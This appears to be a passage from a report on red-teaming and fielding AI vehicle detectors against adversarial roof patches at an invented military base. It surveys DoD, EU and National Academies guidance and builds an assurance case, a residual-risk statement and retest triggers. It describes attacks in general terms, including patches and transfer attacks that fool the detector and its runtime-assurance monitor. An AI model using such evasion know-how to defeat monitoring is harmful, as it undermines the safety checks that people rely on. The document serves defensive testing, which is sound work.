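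The team can run the new model on its old flight recordings to check whether the clean results have changed and whether the old patches still work. The recordings can't show how the model would respond to a patch computed against it, so the team still has to print the strongest new patch and fly again, starting with the heights and angles at which the old ones worked best.

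## What does official guidance ask for, and what should a fielding decision rest on?

Repeating the attacks after every change takes time and money, and eventually an official has to decide whether the system is good enough to use. US military guidance tells programmes to test AI systems against deliberate attacks, but its passages on adversarial testing don't state how many successful attacks are acceptable, so each programme has to set and defend its own limit.

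### What the Pentagon asks testers to do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, has the firmest wording of the official guidance. Live-fire testing examines whether a system survives attack and, if it is a weapon, how lethal it is. The department issued its guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and a companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), in September.

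The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2024) had already announced four test frameworks, which cover the model, the people who use it, its integration into a larger system, and its performance in operations. The table follows the February guidebook's summary of these frameworks. The National Academies committee advised the Air Force in 2023. Tradewind AI offers a checklist for responsible AI (RAI), the *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*.

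| Source | What testers should do about attacks | What the programme has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, manual | Include evasion, poisoning and attempts to extract information in live-fire tests | Performance measures, required scores and criteria for retesting |
| Department of Defense, February guidebook | Search for the worst case, using each result to choose the next test | Minimum performance, worked out from the mission |
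| Department of Defense, September guidebook | Attack repeatedly by different methods, before and after fielding | Acceptable behaviour, in writing, before deployment |
| CDAO, frameworks | Build tests from a threat model and create adversarial examples | Scores that trigger action after fielding |
| National Academies | Test against threats that red teams find, and test the monitoring software | Required performance, and how much of it to trade for robustness |
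| Tradewind AI, checklist | Confirm that someone has tested the system against perturbations and attacks | How to test, and which result is good enough |

Under the manual, live-fire tests "must" include evasion, but tests of the AI model itself "may" include its performance under adversarial attack, which leaves that part optional. The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so it covers a detector that draws boxes but doesn't appear to cover a vision-language model that writes descriptions of satellite scenes, like those Fu and colleagues attacked.

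The manual also requires testers to keep an independent set of test images that the developer never sees. The set has to include examples unlike the training data and should grow over time. It would make sense to treat patches the same way, because a developer who knows which patches the testers will use can train the detector on them.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that issued the manual, also approves exceptions to these rules for the programmes it oversees. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. With fewer people, it will probably examine fewer programmes closely, so enforcing the rules will depend more on each programme's own testers.

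Both guidebooks are advisory. In the February one, the Department of Defense gives two meanings of "robustness". Some engineers use it to mean insensitivity to small changes in the input, and others to mean acceptable performance even in the worst case. For a mission, a system is robust if it performs acceptably in all the conditions it will meet. A detector could therefore pass a test with faint noise and still perform unacceptably in other conditions that a base commander needs it to handle.

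The February guidebook also mentions tools that search automatically for damaging inputs. All of them require an accredited simulation, meaning one that the responsible authority has approved for this use. Many teams won't have one for patches seen from the air, since even Kitware was still comparing its simulated images with real ones in early 2026.

In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. It also says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many serious failures are very rare, so it wants red teams to keep attacking autonomous systems after fielding. However, the guidebook covers a detector that steers a drone but excludes decision aids that take no physical action, such as the same detector used only to alert an analyst.

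The National Academies committee is more sceptical than the other sources about attacks. It found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected Air Force system. But it concedes that transfer attacks could get round this protection. Fu and colleagues later fooled a commercial model without access to it, so the concession matters more than the finding.

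The National Academies committee's main remedy is zero trust, a security approach that checks every user, device and flow of data instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. According to its report, authenticating all the parts, including the sensors, largely deals with attacks on a deployed system. That is plausible for digital attacks, but authentication does nothing against an adversarial patch placed in the scene.

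### Civilian standards and law

IEEE 3129-2023, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifically covers image recognition. It sets out tests and indicators for robustness against both adversarial attacks and common corruption such as blur. Shared indicators make it easier to compare suppliers, but a buyer still has to choose limits that suit the mission.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. The article doesn't define "appropriate" with a number, so a supplier can't comply just by reaching a certain score.

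The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same vehicle detector could be exempt at an air base but covered at a civilian site, if its use there counts as high-risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

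### Should there be a pass mark?

The objection to a fixed pass mark is that developers will tune the system to it. If the contract allows no more than 10% of attacks from a published list to succeed, the developer will train on that list. The National Academies committee found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against novel ones. For example, the patch filter SAC did very badly on a pattern missing from its training data.

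A pass mark also gives the programme a reason to prefer a weak red team. Suppose the red team's best patch hides 8% of vehicles after a week's work and 25% after a month's. If the limit is 10%, the same detector passes a one-week test and fails a one-month test.

Supporters of a pass mark can reply that the limit should apply to the harm, not to a list of attacks. A limit such as "no more than one vehicle in ten reaches the fence unseen" gives the developer no particular pattern to train on. The testers can keep their patches secret, add new families of patches for each test, and agree on a minimum amount of red-team work before testing starts.

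They can also point out what happens without a limit. In the invented trial at the base, the system missed its deadline in most of the passes with an adversarial patch. A commander under pressure to field the system could call that acceptable, and nothing in the report would show otherwise. The Department of Defense wants programmes to document their risk tolerance before deployment. In its February guidebook, it adds that developers generally can't work out the acceptable limits alone, because these depend on the mission.

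The strongest argument against a fixed limit is that the tolerable failure rate depends on the alternative. If guards miss 30% of vehicles without the system, a detector that misses 15% under attack is still an improvement, but a 10% limit would keep it out of use. A fixed limit would also pass a detector that misses 9% and reject one that misses 11%, although a hundred flights are too few to distinguish those rates reliably.

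A badly chosen measure can do further damage. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical chemical-agent detector whose developer earns a bonus for detecting attacks. Training would then penalise missed attacks heavily, which could raise the false-alarm rate until the detector was unusable. The National Academies committee similarly notes that targeting may need high precision at the expense of recall, while surveillance may need the reverse.

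A limit on harm to the mission, set in advance, seems a better basis for a fielding decision than a list of attacks or a description alone. The limit should cover false alarms as well as misses, and the test report should show how the failure rate grew as the red team spent more time. If the system exceeds the limit, a named official can still accept it, but has to explain in writing why the alternative is worse. This approach makes the red team's effort visible, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hire a weak team.

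### An assurance case for the base

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It begins with one overall claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based process of this kind for US defence AI, intended to field useful systems quickly without overlooking critical risks. The September guidebook likewise treats mathematical proofs as evidence in a larger case, alongside test results.

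The base from the earlier examples, for which every fact and number is invented, illustrates this. After the failed trial, the developer retrained the detector on vehicles with covered roofs. The base decided to keep its drone at least 80 metres up, and engineers buried an induction loop, a coil that senses metal, under the road 400 metres from the fence. The team then computed new patches against the retrained detector and flew again.

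The overall claim is narrower than the original requirement:

*By day and in clear weather, with the drone 80 to 100 metres up, the system starts a track within five seconds in at least 90% of approaches by a single pickup or van. This holds for the strongest roof patches up to 1.2 metres wide that the red team could make in four weeks. The system starts no more than one false track an hour.*

The new wording limits the claim to a stated amount of effort by a stated attacker, whereas the old wording covered "any such patch". The rest of the threat model still assumes that the opponent has a copy of the detector but can't access the video link.

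| Smaller claim | Invented evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent can't reach the video link | A red team tried for two weeks and failed | A better-funded intruder might succeed |
| The team looked hard for a strong patch | It computed 60 patches by three methods. In simulation, the best delayed the track in 7% of passes at 80 to 100 metres and 64% at 40 metres | A more skilled attacker might do better |
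| The detector resists printed patches | 2 late tracks in 61 flights with the three best patches | All the flights were on one road in summer |
| A plain cover doesn't defeat it | 0 late tracks in 29 flights with the most damaging control patch | The team flew only one control design |
| It works without an attack | 0 late tracks in 29 flights with a clean roof | The roofs were white, grey or blue |
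| False tracks are rare | 4 in 12 hours of video | Traffic was light |

By the calculation in the section on bounds, each of the three sets of flights is just large enough to support a late-track rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence. One more late track with an adversarial patch would have pushed the upper limit for that set above 10%. The 4 false tracks in 12 hours give an upper limit of about 0.8 an hour, which is also within the requirement.

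Flights in the same session share weather, so the team should also report results by session. If both late tracks came from one hazy morning, the team can't infer much from the average about the next hazy morning.

In six check flights at 40 metres, the printed patches delayed the track five times, so poor printing or mounting doesn't explain their weak effect at 80 metres. The flights also show that the case for fielding depends heavily on the height limit.

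No proof supports this case, and even a masking certificate wouldn't show that the tracker starts in time. The team records that it has no proof so that nobody mistakes the 10% limit for a guarantee.

### Looking for what the case leaves out

The people who wrote the claims will have trouble noticing what they left out. The Department of Defense recommends system-theoretic process analysis, which examines each command or alert in a system. Analysts ask what would happen if the command or alert were absent, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.

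In a case study in the September guidebook, experts applied the method to a neural-network-controlled uncrewed aircraft that had already been through the mandatory safety reviews. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The method can help identify missing flight tests, but it can't replace flight testing because it doesn't give probabilities.

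At the base, the alert might stop too soon. The requirement covers when a track must start but not how long it must last. If a patch makes the detector lose the vehicle after eight seconds, the system still meets the requirement, even though the guard may think the vehicle has turned away. The team would have to count how many tracks in its recordings lasted until the vehicle reached the fence.

The analysis would also cover the handover to people. The Department of Defense describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a decision module switches to a simpler, more dependable component when its checks indicate that the machine-learning model can't be trusted. The module might check whether the input looks unlike the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the output.

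This design could help against patches, but it gives the attacker a second target. A patch that fools both the detector and the decision module makes the system give a wrong answer with high confidence, so the red team has to attack both together. The February guidebook also calls for testers to verify that the system switches in time and that the fallback works. If the fallback is a person, testers have to consider fatigue and response time.

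The base chose a simpler option, an alarm that prompts the guard to check the video when a vehicle crosses the loop and the system has no track. The loop senses metal, so a printed pattern has no effect on it. At 60 km/h, a vehicle takes 24 seconds to travel the 400 metres to the fence. The barrier takes 10 seconds to close, so the guard has 14 seconds to look and decide.

### The residual-risk statement

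The residual-risk statement describes, for the person making the decision, the dangers that remain after all the testing and safeguards. It has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the test report. For the base, it might read as follows.

> The system, the base and all the numbers in this statement are invented. This statement covers version 2 of the vehicle detector on the north approach road, which alerts guards but does not control the barrier or any weapon. An opponent can delay or prevent an alert by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof. The test team spent four weeks making the strongest patterns it could. In 61 flights with the best three, the system missed its five-second deadline twice. If future attacks resemble these flights, the team is 95% confident that the system will miss the deadline in fewer than 10% of them. A stronger pattern could make it miss more often,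 and the team cannot say how much more. At 40 metres, the same patterns delayed the alert in five of six flights, so the crew must keep the drone between 80 and 100 metres. If weather forces it lower, a guard must watch the video continuously. The team did not test the system at night, in rain, in snow or with several vehicles at once, nor did it test completely covered roofs, patterns on the bonnet or sides, or any vehicle except pickups and vans. The base must not rely on the system in these conditions. If the system misses a vehicle on the road, the buried loop should give guards 24 seconds' warning at 60 km/h. A driver who leaves the road can avoid the loop, so in the worst case a hostile vehicle reaches the fence without any warning. Guards who watched the same video without the system missed the deadline in 11 of 40 approaches. The base commander judges that, within these limits, the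 system makes the base safer than guards alone. She accepts the remaining risk until 30 April or the first event on the retest list, whichever is sooner.

The least certain part of the statement is the comparison in its last paragraph. Guards in a trial know that someone is watching them and may concentrate harder than they would on an ordinary shift. With the system running, they may also stop watching the video because they expect an alert. The National Academies committee found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. The team could reduce the uncertainty by testing the same guards with and without the system over a full shift.

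The statement also does not multiply the two miss rates. If the detector misses 10% of vehicles and the loop misses 2%, both will miss only 0.2% if the two failures are independent. An opponent who has studied the base would put a patch on the roof and drive around the loop, so the chance that both fail could be close to the detector's 10%.

### Monitoring the system after fielding

The loop also helps the base count missed vehicles, which would otherwise go unnoticed. Each time a vehicle crosses it, software can check whether the detector had started a track in time.

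Suppose the base investigates whenever the system is late for at least four vehicles in a block of 100. If the true rate is 1%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about one block in 54. If the rate has risen to 10%, the rule will trigger an investigation in the first block more than 99% of the time. According to the February guidebook, CDAO's frameworks call for testers and users to set such thresholds after fielding.

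However, ordinary traffic doesn't carry patches, so these counts can stay perfect while the detector becomes easier to attack. The base therefore sends one of its own vehicles down the road each month with a printed patch, without telling the guards. Twelve successful detections in a year would only put the failure rate below 22%, which isn't enough to confirm the original claim. But if the failure rate had risen to 50%, three monthly tests would have an 88% chance of producing at least one failure.

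These runs also test the monitoring. The National Academies committee recommends that testers do something similar for backdoors, by deliberately making the model fail and checking whether the monitor detects it. At the base, the loop alarm should sound whenever the detector misses the patched vehicle. If it doesn't, both the detector and the alarm have failed.

The Department of Defense wants fielded systems to have automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. At this base, the safer mode is a guard who watches the video. Returning to version 1 would be a mistake because it failed the original trial.

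### What should trigger a retest?

Under the manual, a programme manager must include retesting criteria in the plan for sustaining the system. The manual cites new sensors, new data feeds and a rapidly changing threat as reasons old results may stop applying. Under its guidance, testers should also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware, even if nobody has retrained it. An invented list of retesting criteria for the base might look like this:

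| Event | What the base does immediately | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, compression or conversion of the model | Keeps version 2 in use | New attacks, then flights with and without patches |
| New camera, lens or video compression | Has a guard watch the video | Simulation, then a sample of the flights |
| Four or more late tracks in 100 vehicles | Has a guard watch the video | Clean flights first, to look for an ordinary fault |
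| A patched test vehicle gets through | Repeats the run on the same day | Flights with that patch, if it gets through again |
| A new attack on a similar detector | Continues within the limits | Digital attack within two weeks, and flights if it beats the old patches |
| Evidence that an intruder has reached the video link | Stops relying on the system | Threat model and the whole assurance case |
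| First snow | Stops relying on the system until it melts | Flights in snow, if the base wants to extend the limits |

The list doesn't include theft of the detector because the threat model already assumes the opponent has it. If the team had relied on secrecy instead, a theft would have invalidated the case for fielding. This is a practical reason to test against attackers with full knowledge of the detector, even when theft seems unlikely.

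Retesting needs people and money after the system enters service, when programmes normally disband their test teams. The Department of Defense warns that programmes will have to keep the teams, tools and infrastructure in place for AI-enabled systems. The expiry date in the residual-risk statement helps because it requires the base to pay for a new test or stop using the system on 30 April, even if nothing on the list has happened.

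A change of use should also trigger a new case. If the base later connects the detector to an autonomous weapon, the old statement no longer applies, because a false track could then lead to an attack on a delivery van. US policy would require further reviews. According to the February guidebook, the review before fielding includes a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in operation. The team would have to time the whole process, from discovering an adversarial patch that works to installing a detector that resists it.
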